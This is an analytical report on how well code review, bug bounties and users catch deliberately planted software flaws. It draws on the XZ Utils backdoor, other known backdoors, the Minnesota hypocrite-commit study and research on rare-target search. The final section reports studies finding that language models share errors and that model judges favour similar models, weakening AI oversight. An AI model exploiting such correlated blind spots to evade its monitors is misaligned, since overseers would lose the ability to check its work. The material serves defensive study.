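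A rise in the number of reports could produce daily duplicates even if AI hasn't made searchers less independent. Ten times as many reports drawn from the same stock of flaws make about a hundred times as many pairs that could match, so coincidences would become far more common even among independent searchers. The timing is better evidence that AI has made searchers less independent. Independent searchers would seldom find the same flaw in decades-old code on the same day, but people who give the same model the same files easily could. Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for AI-assisted finds to compare with the 12.7% from 2017, so the size of the effect is unknown.

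AI tools have also added many finds that were not repeats. The number of vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). The first person to run a capable new tool on old code may therefore find many new vulnerabilities, but once many people have run it, another user mostly adds repeat reports for the maintainers to handle. AISLE's finds in curl after Mythos had searched it suggest that a different tool may add more than another user of the same one.

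In response, the kernel project now requires people to report AI-found bugs in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. This makes sense if several people have probably already found the same bug, because secrecy then protects users less and keeps searchers from seeing that someone else found it first. But attackers can read the reports too, including any who had not yet run the tool that found the bug.

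### Flaws that don't earn a bounty

Bounty records cover only some of the flaws a hidden adversary might plant. To be paid, a searcher usually has to demonstrate a vulnerability in a system that outsiders can reach. This excludes most internal tools and private code, where a trusted contributor may be able to work unchecked. It also excludes suspicions, such as when a reader notices that a change is oddly written and that its author seemed in a hurry to have it accepted.

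If a searcher finds a planted flaw, the programme will probably record it as an ordinary one, because the searcher is paid for showing that the flaw can be exploited and has no reason to investigate how it got there. Any number of the valid reports could therefore be about planted flaws, so the totals can't be used to estimate how often outsiders catch sabotage.

Some people who find a flaw never report it. Sridhar and Ng estimated that programmes at financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than those in most other industries, a large difference when the median is four. Banks may have better security, but some searchers may also have sold what they found, since criminals can make more money from a flaw in a bank.

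The incentives also favour flaws that are quick to find. A searcher who spends three months on a subtle flaw risks finding nothing, or reporting it second and earning nothing, while a newly opened programme offers easier finds for less work. Maillart and colleagues recommended directing newcomers to older programmes partly for this reason. Without that guidance, old code whose easy flaws are gone will tend to get the least attention, and few of the people the bounty was meant to attract would look for a flaw planted there.

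## Who caught the flaws that were planted on purpose?

Records of ordinary vulnerabilities rarely show whether a flaw was deliberate. Known backdoors are more informative because, once people realise that someone planted a flaw, they usually work out when it went in, who could have seen it and what exposed it. Only a handful of cases are well documented, and in most of them the people who approve changes had no chance to reject the bad one.

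### How XZ Utils got a second maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files, included in Linux distributions (ready-to-install versions of Linux, such as Debian and Fedora). On several of them, OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely, also loads the XZ library. Anyone who controlled the library might be able to get into the server.

Lasse Collin had maintained the project for years in his spare time. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates the first patch from an account called Jia Tan to 29 October 2021. That patch and the ones that followed over the next few months were harmless, even in retrospect. Collin first merged one of them in February 2022.

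In April 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's work was taking too long to be merged. Collin had already merged four of Jia Tan's patches. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow, wrote that "my resources are too limited", and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

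The complaints got harsher. Kumar wrote in June that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and he reminded the list that this was an unpaid hobby project. Ens sympathized, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

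Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, treats Jia Tan, Ens and Kumar as three identities working towards the same handover. Cox notes that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in leaked data, and thinks they were probably fakes. Nobody has proved this, but it is the natural reading. If it is right, the several dissatisfied users Collin thought he was hearing from were one adversary.

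Fake accounts also make it harder to count independent reviewers. Requiring two people to approve each change helps only if the project knows that the two accounts belong to different people.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes directly. Collin published his last release in January 2023, and Jia Tan published their first in March. The Intercept (2024) points out that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. Collin still looked at some of the work. In June 2023 he reworked and merged a speed improvement from a newcomer, Hans Jansen, which the backdoor later used. Cox says the change could have been innocent on its own. Jansen then disappeared until March 2024, when the account came back to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version.

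Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, thinks one volunteer's exhaustion only partly explains what happened, because paid and rested maintainers also welcome help from strangers. He expects that an attacker willing to spend years on the effort could reach a position of trust in many important projects. Collin's judgment of Jia Tan was reasonable on the evidence he had, because he had read the patches and they were good.

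### The five weeks after release

Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and published it the next day in version 5.6.0. Version 5.6.1, the only other affected release, followed on 9 March with an updated backdoor. Debian put 5.6.0 into its development version within two days and into its testing version by 5 March. The backdoor also reached Fedora's development version, the Fedora 40 beta, and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a distribution that takes new software continuously. Few ordinary servers had it, because most run older, stable versions.

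Users of the Gentoo distribution reported crashes on the day of the release, although these seem to have come from an ordinary bug in the new version. On 4 March, people at Red Hat began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for misuse of memory. The backdoor did cause these errors. Jia Tan offered an explanation and a fix, which Cox calls "a misdirection, but an effective one".

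Red Hat's testers noticed an anomaly and raised it with the people responsible for the code, as good testers should, but one of those people was the saboteur. The author is usually the best person to ask about an accidental flaw, because they know the code and want it fixed. If the flaw was planted, asking the author warns the adversary and gives them time to repair whatever gave them away.

The backdoor also nearly failed for a reason unrelated to detection. On 29 February, a developer who was trimming unnecessary dependencies from another part of Linux, and not looking for sabotage, proposed removing the link through which the XZ library reached OpenSSH. The project accepted the change on 5 March, and it would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

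### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running Debian's development version. Over several weeks, he had noticed remote logins using an unusual amount of processor time and had seen some Valgrind errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. He traced the delay to the XZ library, which was running code that should not have been there.

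At first he thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy. When he realised the code came from the XZ project itself, he chose not to report it there, because a maintainer seemed to be involved. He told Debian and a private list of distributors' security staff on 28 March, and Debian withdrew the release that day. Jia Tan was asking Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1 on the same day.

Freund published his findings on 29 March and wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. Florian Weimer had isolated the malicious code, and Vegard Nossum had written a script to help people check their machines. In a follow-up message, Freund agreed that he should have said more about the many others who had helped.

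The XZ backdoor had been public for 33 days when it was found. Accidental flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average, and at that rate only about 2% would be found within 33 days. The backdoor was found so quickly because it caused slowdowns and errors, and there is no sign that anyone found it by reading the code.

| Period | Who could have noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
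| October 2021 to mid-2022 | Collin, reading patches one by one | Accepted good patches, with nothing in them to find |
| April to June 2022 | Everyone on the mailing list | Cox lists nobody who questioned the new accounts |
| December 2022 to February 2024 | Collin, now sharing control | Reviewed some changes and left releases to Jia Tan |
| 23 and 24 February 2024 | Collin, and anyone following the project | Nobody is known to have objected |
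| 24 February to 27 March | Distributors and their testers | Adopted the releases; some saw errors and received a false explanation |
| By 28 March | Freund, as a user | Traced the slowdown and warned distributors, bypassing the maintainers |

More reviewers in the first two years would have changed nothing, because Jia Tan's work was genuine. An extra reviewer with the power to block changes could have mattered in February 2024, if they were honest, careful and willing to question a colleague of two years. The case doesn't show how likely such a reviewer would have been to spot the problem, because there wasn't one.

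### Other known backdoors

In 2003, the Linux kernel's developers kept their master copy in BitKeeper and published a second copy for people who preferred another tool, CVS. On 5 November, Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, noticed a change in the second copy that had no record of approval. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that someone had broken into the server and inserted it. Lemos (2003), in *Attempted attack on Linux kernel foiled*, reports that the developers detected it within 24 hours. The change never reached the master copy.

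**Juniper ScreenOS, 2015.** Juniper Networks announced in December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of some of its firewalls. One part let an attacker log in as an administrator, and another could let an eavesdropper decrypt private traffic. Some of the code dated from 2012, so Juniper's staff, the only people who could read the source code, took about three years to find it. After the announcement, outside researchers examined the released software and worked out much of what the code did within days.

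In 2018, Dominic Tarr gave control of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package he no longer used, to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer made it depend on another package, which soon contained code to steal bitcoin from users of a particular wallet. The malicious code was public for about six weeks. Developers had seen an unexplained warning about an outdated function, and a student who looked into the package reported what was in it.

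**PHP, 2021.** On 28 March, someone put two malicious changes on the PHP project's own code server under the names of two well-known developers. Other contributors spotted the first within hours, during routine review of changes that had already gone in, and the project removed both before any release. The reviewers clearly succeeded, but the changes weren't subtle, so this case is weak evidence of how reviewers would do against a careful adversary.

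**npm packages, 2025.** In September 2025, an attacker tricked the maintainer of chalk, debug and other very popular JavaScript packages into giving up his login details for npm, the main JavaScript package registry. The attacker then published versions that tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. A security company's automated monitoring flagged the new versions, some developers noticed their builds had stopped working, and the versions were gone after about two hours.

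| Case | Time undetected | Who found it | Review or symptom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel (2003) | Under a day | McVoy, then readers of the mailing list | A missing approval record, then review |
| Juniper ScreenOS (2015) | About three years | Juniper's staff | Review |
| event-stream (2018) | About six weeks | Users | Symptom |
| PHP (2021) | Hours | Other contributors | Review after acceptance |
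| XZ Utils (2024) | 33 days | Freund | Symptom |
| npm packages (2025) | About two hours | Automated monitoring and users | Scanning and a symptom |

In five of the six cases, the attacker didn't have to persuade an independent reviewer to accept the malicious code. The attackers in 2003, 2021 and 2025 broke into a server or took over an account, and those behind event-stream and XZ had been given control of the project. In the sixth case, Juniper has not explained how the code got into ScreenOS. These cases are therefore nearly useless for estimating how well reviewers do when a hidden adversary submits a flaw for approval, though they do show that an adversary who can avoid independent review often will.

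The 2003 case started an argument about the many-eyes hypothesis. A reader credited the catch to the hundreds of people reading open-source code. McVoy, posting as lm (2003) in *One attempt thwarted*, called this nonsense. He said his company trained its engineers to be paranoid, and asked why none of the other people had noticed. The reader replied that McVoy's engineers were among those hundreds and had just found the flaw first.

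A comment on Princeton CITP's *Linux Backdoor Attempt Thwarted* complicates both stories. According to the comment, the tool McVoy used to produce the second copy gave a warning when it detected that someone had altered that copy. McVoy still had to take the warning seriously, and he didn't at first see what the change did. In an exchange preserved by Ladd (2003), another mailing list reader, Chad Kitching, suggested that it looked like a backdoor. McVoy agreed and admitted, "I missed that".

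An automatic comparison found the change, and a volunteer recognised it. This fits Torvalds's point, in correcting Raymond's law, that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it. It also suggests checking whether each change was approved, which takes less work than extra reading. This check works equally well on obvious and subtle changes because it doesn't depend on understanding the code. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had the authority to approve changes.

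Raymond had also been confident that the community would trace a back door to its author. In 2003 nobody found out who had broken into the server. Developers knew within a day which account was behind the XZ backdoor, but nobody has identified the person or people using it. Corbet thinks it reasonable to suspect a state, given the patience and resources involved, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

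### The University of Minnesota's patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested what happens when someone deliberately submits flawed changes for review. They sent small patches to Linux kernel developers under false names. Each patch appeared to fix a minor bug but was meant to introduce a more serious one. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to the code), and a leading security conference accepted their paper about them.

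Wu and Lu (2020) responded to objections from other researchers and developers by describing their procedure in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They said they had sent three incorrect patches, each changing fewer than five lines. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu immediately pointed out the bug, supplied a correct version and asked the maintainer not to use the first one. They said that maintainers agreed to this in all three cases and that none of the bad patches entered any version of Linux. By this account, reviewers were ready to accept the flaws, and the researchers themselves prevented any harm.

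The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, concluded instead in May 2021 that the review process had worked. The board found that developers and maintainers had caught or ignored all the incorrect changes, according to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*.

Sources differ on how many of the patches were flawed. Neowin says that the researchers admitted to five invalid ones. The news site LWN, quoted by destinyland in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, explains that they sent five patches, but one was an ordinary fix posted from the wrong account, and another was valid because the researchers got its intended bug wrong. That leaves three with real bugs. In a May 2021 statement that Cook (2021) quotes on the kernel mailing list, the university agreed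 that the study had consisted of four patches, one of them valid.

LWN adds that maintainers accepted none of the three, "though the reasons for rejection were not always the bugs in question". Those reasons matter more than the count, because a maintainer who ignores a patch or rejects it for its style protects users from that patch without recognising the flaw. The board's phrase "caught or ignored" counts such patches together with those whose flaws were recognised. The difference hardly matters if the contributor is honest, but a hidden adversary whose patch was merely ignored is still trusted.

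The researchers' account of what reviewers missed is also disputed. In *Looking back at the UMN episode*, error27 (2021), a kernel developer who had reviewed one of the patches, complains that the researchers blamed him for missing something that was not a bug. He had caught other bugs in the same patch and had explained by email why this code was harmless, but the researchers did not change their view.

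Both sides had reason to favour their own version. A paper about weaknesses in review is more striking if reviewers fail, and the board was judging a process that its own members help to run. The board's version is probably more accurate about what entered Linux, since the university accepted the board's findings. But reviewers might not have recognised every flaw if the researchers had stayed silent.

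Three patches are too few for any meaningful statistical analysis, according to Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering. If reviewers independently accepted 63% of such patches, they would still reject all three about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with review that stops nearly all planted flaws and with review that lets most of them through.

A larger version of the experiment is unlikely without the developers' agreement. Wu and Lu (2021) had not asked for that agreement, and they withdrew the paper in April 2021, saying they had studied the kernel community without appropriate consent. Researchers could run such a test openly, telling a few senior maintainers in advance and letting them stop a bad patch.

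### Checking everything else the same people had done

In April 2021, another Minnesota researcher posted a faulty patch based on the output of a new bug-finding tool. Kernel developers took it for more deliberate sabotage. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned the university from contributing and posted 190 changes that would undo its earlier work. The tool-based patches turned out to be careless but honest.

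Developers then re-examined the university's past contributions to the kernel. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the board's results for 435 commits:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
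| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

The university told the board that every patch its researchers sent before August 2020 was in good faith, and the board found no reason to doubt this in its review. Ordinary kernel reviewers had still let through at least 64 patches that were wrong, or about 15%. Other developers had already corrected 25 of these in the normal course of work, but the other 39 were still uncorrected when people went back to look.

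This is a small natural experiment on additional review, and the result is fairly encouraging. When developers had a reason to examine a particular set of changes closely, they found more mistakes than everybody had found in the years before. But the figures don't give a general error rate for Linux. Many of the patches dealt with obscure bugs that are hard to trigger, and an incorrect patch isn't necessarily a vulnerability. The second review may also have missed some errors.

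It also took a lot of work. According to a reader's comment on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the board thanked 85 developers for taking part. That is about five commits each, which is manageable for a project as big as Linux, whereas XZ had only two maintainers, one of whom was the adversary.

The 64 honest errors show why it is hard to infer intent from a flaw. If someone had planted one bad change among these 435, reviewers would have had 65 wrong changes to explain, and there might have been nothing in the code to mark the planted one. One kernel developer argued that malicious patches would be easier to catch than innocent mistakes. Another, viro (2021), asked in *An update on the UMN affair* for any evidence that a malicious plan leaves recognisable features in a patch, and nobody seems to have much. If he is right to be sceptical, the rate at which reviewers miss honest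 mistakes is a reasonable first estimate for planted ones, though probably too low, because an adversary can choose which flaw to plant.

Re-examining a suspect's work requires knowing which work is theirs. The deceptive patches came from accounts under invented names, so the ban on university addresses would not have stopped them. The board could include those accounts because the researchers had disclosed them, which a real adversary would not have done, and even then it missed one. The university's statement mentions a visiting student who had sent four patches from a private email address, none of which maintainers had accepted.

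Within hours of the XZ discovery, people started checking Jia Tan's other work. Delalande (2024) replied to Freund's announcement by asking for extra scrutiny of a recent series of kernel patches that named Jia Tan as a maintainer of the kernel's own XZ code. The patches had reached a testing version of Linux but, according to Corbet, never the main one. Boehs (2024), in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, went back to the account's first known contribution, a 2021 change to libarchive, another compression project. The change did slightly more than its description said and weakened a safety measure. Someone had merged it without discussion, and it stayed for more than two years until the XZ backdoor gave people a reason to look.

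It is unclear whether the libarchive change was sabotage. In 2021 it presumably looked like a beginner's isolated mistake, hardly worth a second thought. It became suspicious only because of what the same account did later. Recognising a flaw as planted is useful because it gives people a reason to recheck the same account's other changes.

The drawback is that suspicion also falls on honest people. Most of the Minnesota contributors whose work was reviewed had done nothing deceptive. Cook conceded on the mailing list that one announcement about the re-review had not clearly separated deliberate flaws from valid fixes. He defended checking everything as due diligence, which seems fair, since after one confirmed deception nobody could tell which of the 435 commits were safe without checking them.

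### Malicious packages

Six famous cases are too few for averages. Package registries, the public collections from which programmers download ready-made code, provide many more cases. Examples include npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Most registries let anyone publish a package without a reviewer's approval, so their cases show how well people and tools catch malicious code after it becomes available.

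Marc Ohm and colleagues (2020), in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, gathered 174 malicious packages that attackers used between late 2015 and late 2019. On average, a package was available for 209 days before anyone publicly reported it, and the longest took 1,216 days. Most had names similar to a popular package's, so that someone who mistyped the popular name would install the malicious package instead. The attacks needed only a few victims, and few people read the packages' code, which probably helps explain why they stayed available for so long.

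That figure is now out of date. Security companies have since begun to scan new packages automatically as they appear, and the malicious versions of chalk and debug lasted about two hours in 2025. Those packages were among the most popular in the world, so many people were bound to notice trouble, and the case doesn't show that detection in general has become 2,500 times as fast. A malicious package with a few dozen users may still last much longer.

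Most malicious packages are also quite unlike the work of a hidden adversary. The attackers who publish them want quick results, and the code has to do something a scanner can look for, such as stealing passwords as soon as somebody installs it. Jia Tan, by contrast, spent more than two years building a reputation before doing anything harmful. Fast detection of crude packages is therefore only weak evidence about whether reviewers would catch a trusted insider.

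### The cases nobody knows about

As with accidental flaws, the record leaves out backdoors that nobody noticed, and these would lower the true detection rate by an unknowable amount. Corbet writes that there have not been many attempts to put such a backdoor into core free software, "at least, that we have detected".

The missing cases also distort the record of how people find backdoors. If 50 of 100 planted backdoors cause visible trouble, and people find 45 of those but only three of the other 50, then 94% of the 48 known cases will have had a symptom. Somebody reading that record would conclude that nearly all backdoors cause visible trouble, although half of them don't and people find only 6% of those.

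The detection times are misleading in the same way. A backdoor planted in 2024 that survives for ten years can't appear in any comparison before 2034, so the recent cases we know about are always ones that were caught quickly. Juniper's three years may be more typical than XZ's 33 days, or both may be shorter than is typical.

Attempts that fail early are also missing, and including them would raise the detection rate. A maintainer who ignores a strange patch or declines a stranger's offer to take over seldom tells anyone, and may never suspect an attack. In one example from April 2024, soon after the XZ discovery, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported receiving a series of similar emails under different names. The emails urged it to update a popular project because of unspecified vulnerabilities. The senders asked to become maintainers, although they had done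 little for the project before. The foundation gave none of them access, and its team had recognised a similar pattern at two projects elsewhere. Solar Designer (2024), who moderates a security mailing list, quotes the announcement.

These approaches may have come from attackers or just from pushy volunteers. If they were attacks, the people who refused them did more good than anyone could have done by reading the code later. The pattern became notable enough to publish only after the XZ affair, so many earlier refusals may have gone unrecorded.

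It is hard to guess which group of missing cases is larger. The refusals could easily matter more for estimating the chance that a random attempt succeeds, since most attackers are presumably not very good. They matter much less for a capable adversary who has already been let into a project. In that case the undetected successes are the more worrying gap, and nobody has found a way to count them.

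Attempts to plant flaws may also be rare. Corbet suggests that a skilled attacker could usually exploit an existing vulnerability instead of taking the risk of planting one, which is plausible given how long accidental flaws last. He adds, while admitting it may be wishful thinking, that better security could be making existing flaws harder to exploit and pushing some attackers towards slower, riskier schemes. If so, AI systems that remove old vulnerabilities could make planting new ones relatively more attractive.

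*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026), a paper on detecting backdoors automatically, says that known backdoor attempts on widely used projects "were stopped only by luck and manual review". That fairly describes the known cases, although users who refused to tolerate strange behaviour might also deserve credit.

### Was XZ a success or a narrow escape?

Corbet describes two opposite reactions to the XZ discovery. Some people saw it as proof of the community's strength, because a sophisticated attack was stopped, probably before it achieved its aim. Others thought the discovery was incredibly lucky, and that a disaster had been almost inevitable given how little support maintainers get. He thinks both views can be true.

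The case for strength rests on what happened after Freund became curious. He had no special access and had never worked on XZ, but he could trace a slow login through several programs by different authors to its cause. Strangers then helped him analyse it, and distributions withdrew the releases within a day or so. With closed software, an outside user who noticed the same delay might have been able to do little except complain to the vendor. Juniper's customers, for example, couldn't read the source code of their firewalls.

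Earlier events suggest that luck played a part. The attacker's mistakes made the backdoor slow and caused memory errors. Freund happened to be running a pre-release system and to care about a half-second delay, and when he saw it, he remembered the earlier errors. Other people had seen some of the same signs without discovering the cause.

Raymond's original argument about a varied crowd of users fits the XZ case quite well. The bug was easy for Freund, a database engineer used to measuring small delays. The case is good evidence for Raymond's claim about users who run into problems, but not for his later claim that people reading each new release would spot a back door within days.

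Suppose each user of a test version has a one in 1,000 chance of investigating a delay like the one Freund saw. If users act independently, the chance that at least one investigates is 63% with 1,000 users and 86% with 2,000. More testers with different habits would therefore have helped against the backdoor that Jia Tan released. If the backdoor had run at normal speed and caused no errors, they would have had nothing to investigate, and catching it would have depended on someone reading and understanding the code.

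## Do reviewers stay alert and independent when threats are rare?

In most of the calculations so far, each reviewer has a fixed chance of catching a given flaw. In practice, that chance also depends on how often the reviewer expects to find a flaw, who else is reviewing, and which tools and assumptions the reviewers share.

### When there is almost never anything to find

People searching images tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for targets in displays that somewhat resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If misses were independent, two searchers who each miss 30% would together miss 9%, still slightly more than one searcher who misses 7%.

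*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that later experiments found the effect in searches of baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions, and among drivers watching for hazards. In the largest synthesis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion (how much evidence they want before they report a target) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, which is a very large effect. Their sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from harmless items) didn't reliably change. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices.

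The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

A reviewer whose criterion has risen may still notice an odd line of code, but will more readily dismiss it. This is usually right, because nearly every odd line is an honest mistake or a matter of taste, and it keeps false alarms down. But it also makes the reviewer more likely to dismiss a line that a malicious contributor planted.

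The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every display whether they had been right, which gave them constant confirmation that there was nothing to find. Code reviewers seldom learn whether a change they approved was sound, so the shift may be smaller for them than in experiments with feedback.

### Evidence against the effect

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of these misses happen because people accidentally press the wrong key. They had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects, without feedback. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

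| Displays containing a tool | Missed, with no way to correct | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as the first group. People had apparently got into the habit of pressing "absent" and noticed the tool just after responding.

This is encouraging for people who sort a picture every few seconds. It is less relevant to code review, because a reviewer who approves a change after ten minutes probably didn't do so by pressing the wrong button. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also note that letting people correct their answers didn't remove the effect in harder searches.

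Radiology is a closer comparison because it involves trained people making slower judgments. A 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that the rarity of disease had no significant effect on radiologists' overall accuracy. But the study's measure of accuracy would not change if radiologists simply became more reluctant to report disease, and a later analysis of the same data found signs that they had.

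The best evidence from real work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. False positives rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

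The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting. Evans and colleagues thought motivation was an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should care more about patients who seem real. Interruptions and time pressure in the clinic could still explain some of the gap.

### Rare kinds of threat

A particular kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. Mitroff and Biggs studied this in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from millions of searches in a game that simulates airport baggage screening. Players looked for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to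 Be Missed*. Matching one player with a 92% chance of spotting an item would take eight independent players with a 27% chance each.

Some of this gap may come from unfamiliarity, because players had little practice recognising the rarest items. Code reviewers would have the same problem. They see a missing check on user input fairly often, but most will never knowingly see a planted flaw, and an adversary can choose a kind they have never encountered.

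None of the low-prevalence experiments used code. Most had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, whereas the earlier example of 100 sabotaged changes in a million is a rate of 0.01%. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose more as targets became rarer, though few studies have tested rates below 1%. In the code review experiments by Braz and colleagues, every sample contained a vulnerability and each participant reviewed only one, so participants had no time to get used to finding nothing, as a maintainer may have done over years. The catch rates from code review experiments are therefore probably too high for real sabotage, but nobody has measured by how much.

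### A second pair of eyes in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. Researchers have studied whether this double-checking prevents errors, so it is a useful comparison for projects that require two approvals for a change.

A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, described in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found insufficient evidence that two nurses let fewer errors through than one. Of the review's three good-quality studies, one found a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, one did not, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check.

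A second check has helped in some places. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a 29% reduction. The researchers questioned whether so small a difference mattered to patients. In intensive care units, *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (2024) linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of missed doses. The study was not randomised, so the nurses who double-checked may also have been less busy or more careful.

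Reductions of 29% and 30% are worth having when errors can kill people. But they imply that the second nurse stopped fewer than a third of the errors that would otherwise have got through.

Other studies are harder to interpret. When one Australian hospital switched from two nurses to one for several kinds of medicine, staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year (*Medication safety in acute care in Australia*). That is far too few errors to show that the second nurse made no difference. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, found that units double-checking only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units double-checking every drug. Yet units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked every drug. If the checks explained the results,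 units with none should have done worst, so differences in how units report errors are a likelier explanation.

Nurses often skip the second check or don't do it independently. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses did the check for about half of the doses in some studies and nearly all in others. They skipped it when they were busy, when no colleague was free, or when they trusted the colleague who had prepared the dose. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation study, staff completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check. A second nurse who already knows the first one's answer may just confirm it, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. Each nurse may also pay less attention because the other is there, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

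The hospital studies are therefore a poor test of two truly independent checks. They are better evidence of what happens when an organisation requires a second check but doesn't make time for it, which is probably closer to how a busy software project works. A second reviewer on a pull request can usually see that a colleague has already approved it, and may know that the colleague is more senior.

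### When extra guards reduce security

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Guards may slack off because they expect others to be watching. Managers may take more risks because the extra guards make them feel safe. Any new guard could also be an insider who helps thieves or attacks the site.

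Reviewers would have to slack off severely to cancel out the benefit of adding more of them. Suppose one reviewer working alone has a 30% chance of finding a flaw. Two independent reviewers would do no better than that only if each one's chance fell to about 16%, and five only if each one's chance fell to about 7%. Some loss of effort is likely, but reviewers would have to nearly stop reading for their chances to fall that far.

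The evidence from code review is mixed. Peter Rigby and colleagues at Meta suspected that changes assigned to a whole team were waiting because everyone left them to somebody else. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* describes their 2023 randomised trial with about 12,500 authors, in which reviews finished much sooner when the system also assigned a named person. This supports the idea that responsibility gets diluted in a group, but the trial measured speed, and a named reviewer who responds quickly may not read more carefully. The Lucent experiment found no sign of slacking in larger groups, as members of four-person teams individually found as many defects as members of pairs. However, those reviewers each had to prepare for a meeting with the author, where having nothing to report might have been embarrassing.

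Sagan's point about managers applies to users and maintainers too. Mailman's users apparently each assumed that someone else had checked the code. A maintainer who knows that five people will review a change may merge it with less thought, and the five may review it less carefully because they know the maintainer has the final word.

The insider problem depends on what each new reviewer has the power to do. If a project has 20 people who can each approve a change alone, and each has a 1% chance of being a hidden adversary, there is an 18% chance that at least one is. XZ Utils had this problem with only two maintainers. Someone who can comment on changes but not approve them adds much less risk, though they can still vouch for an accomplice's work or learn what the other reviewers look for. Requiring several approvals also limits what one corrupt reviewer can do, unless that person controls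 several accounts.

### The same mistakes from different models

Reviewers who share an AI tool can miss the same flaws, and using different tools helps only if the tools fail on different things.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether models err independently by comparing more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models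 improved, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

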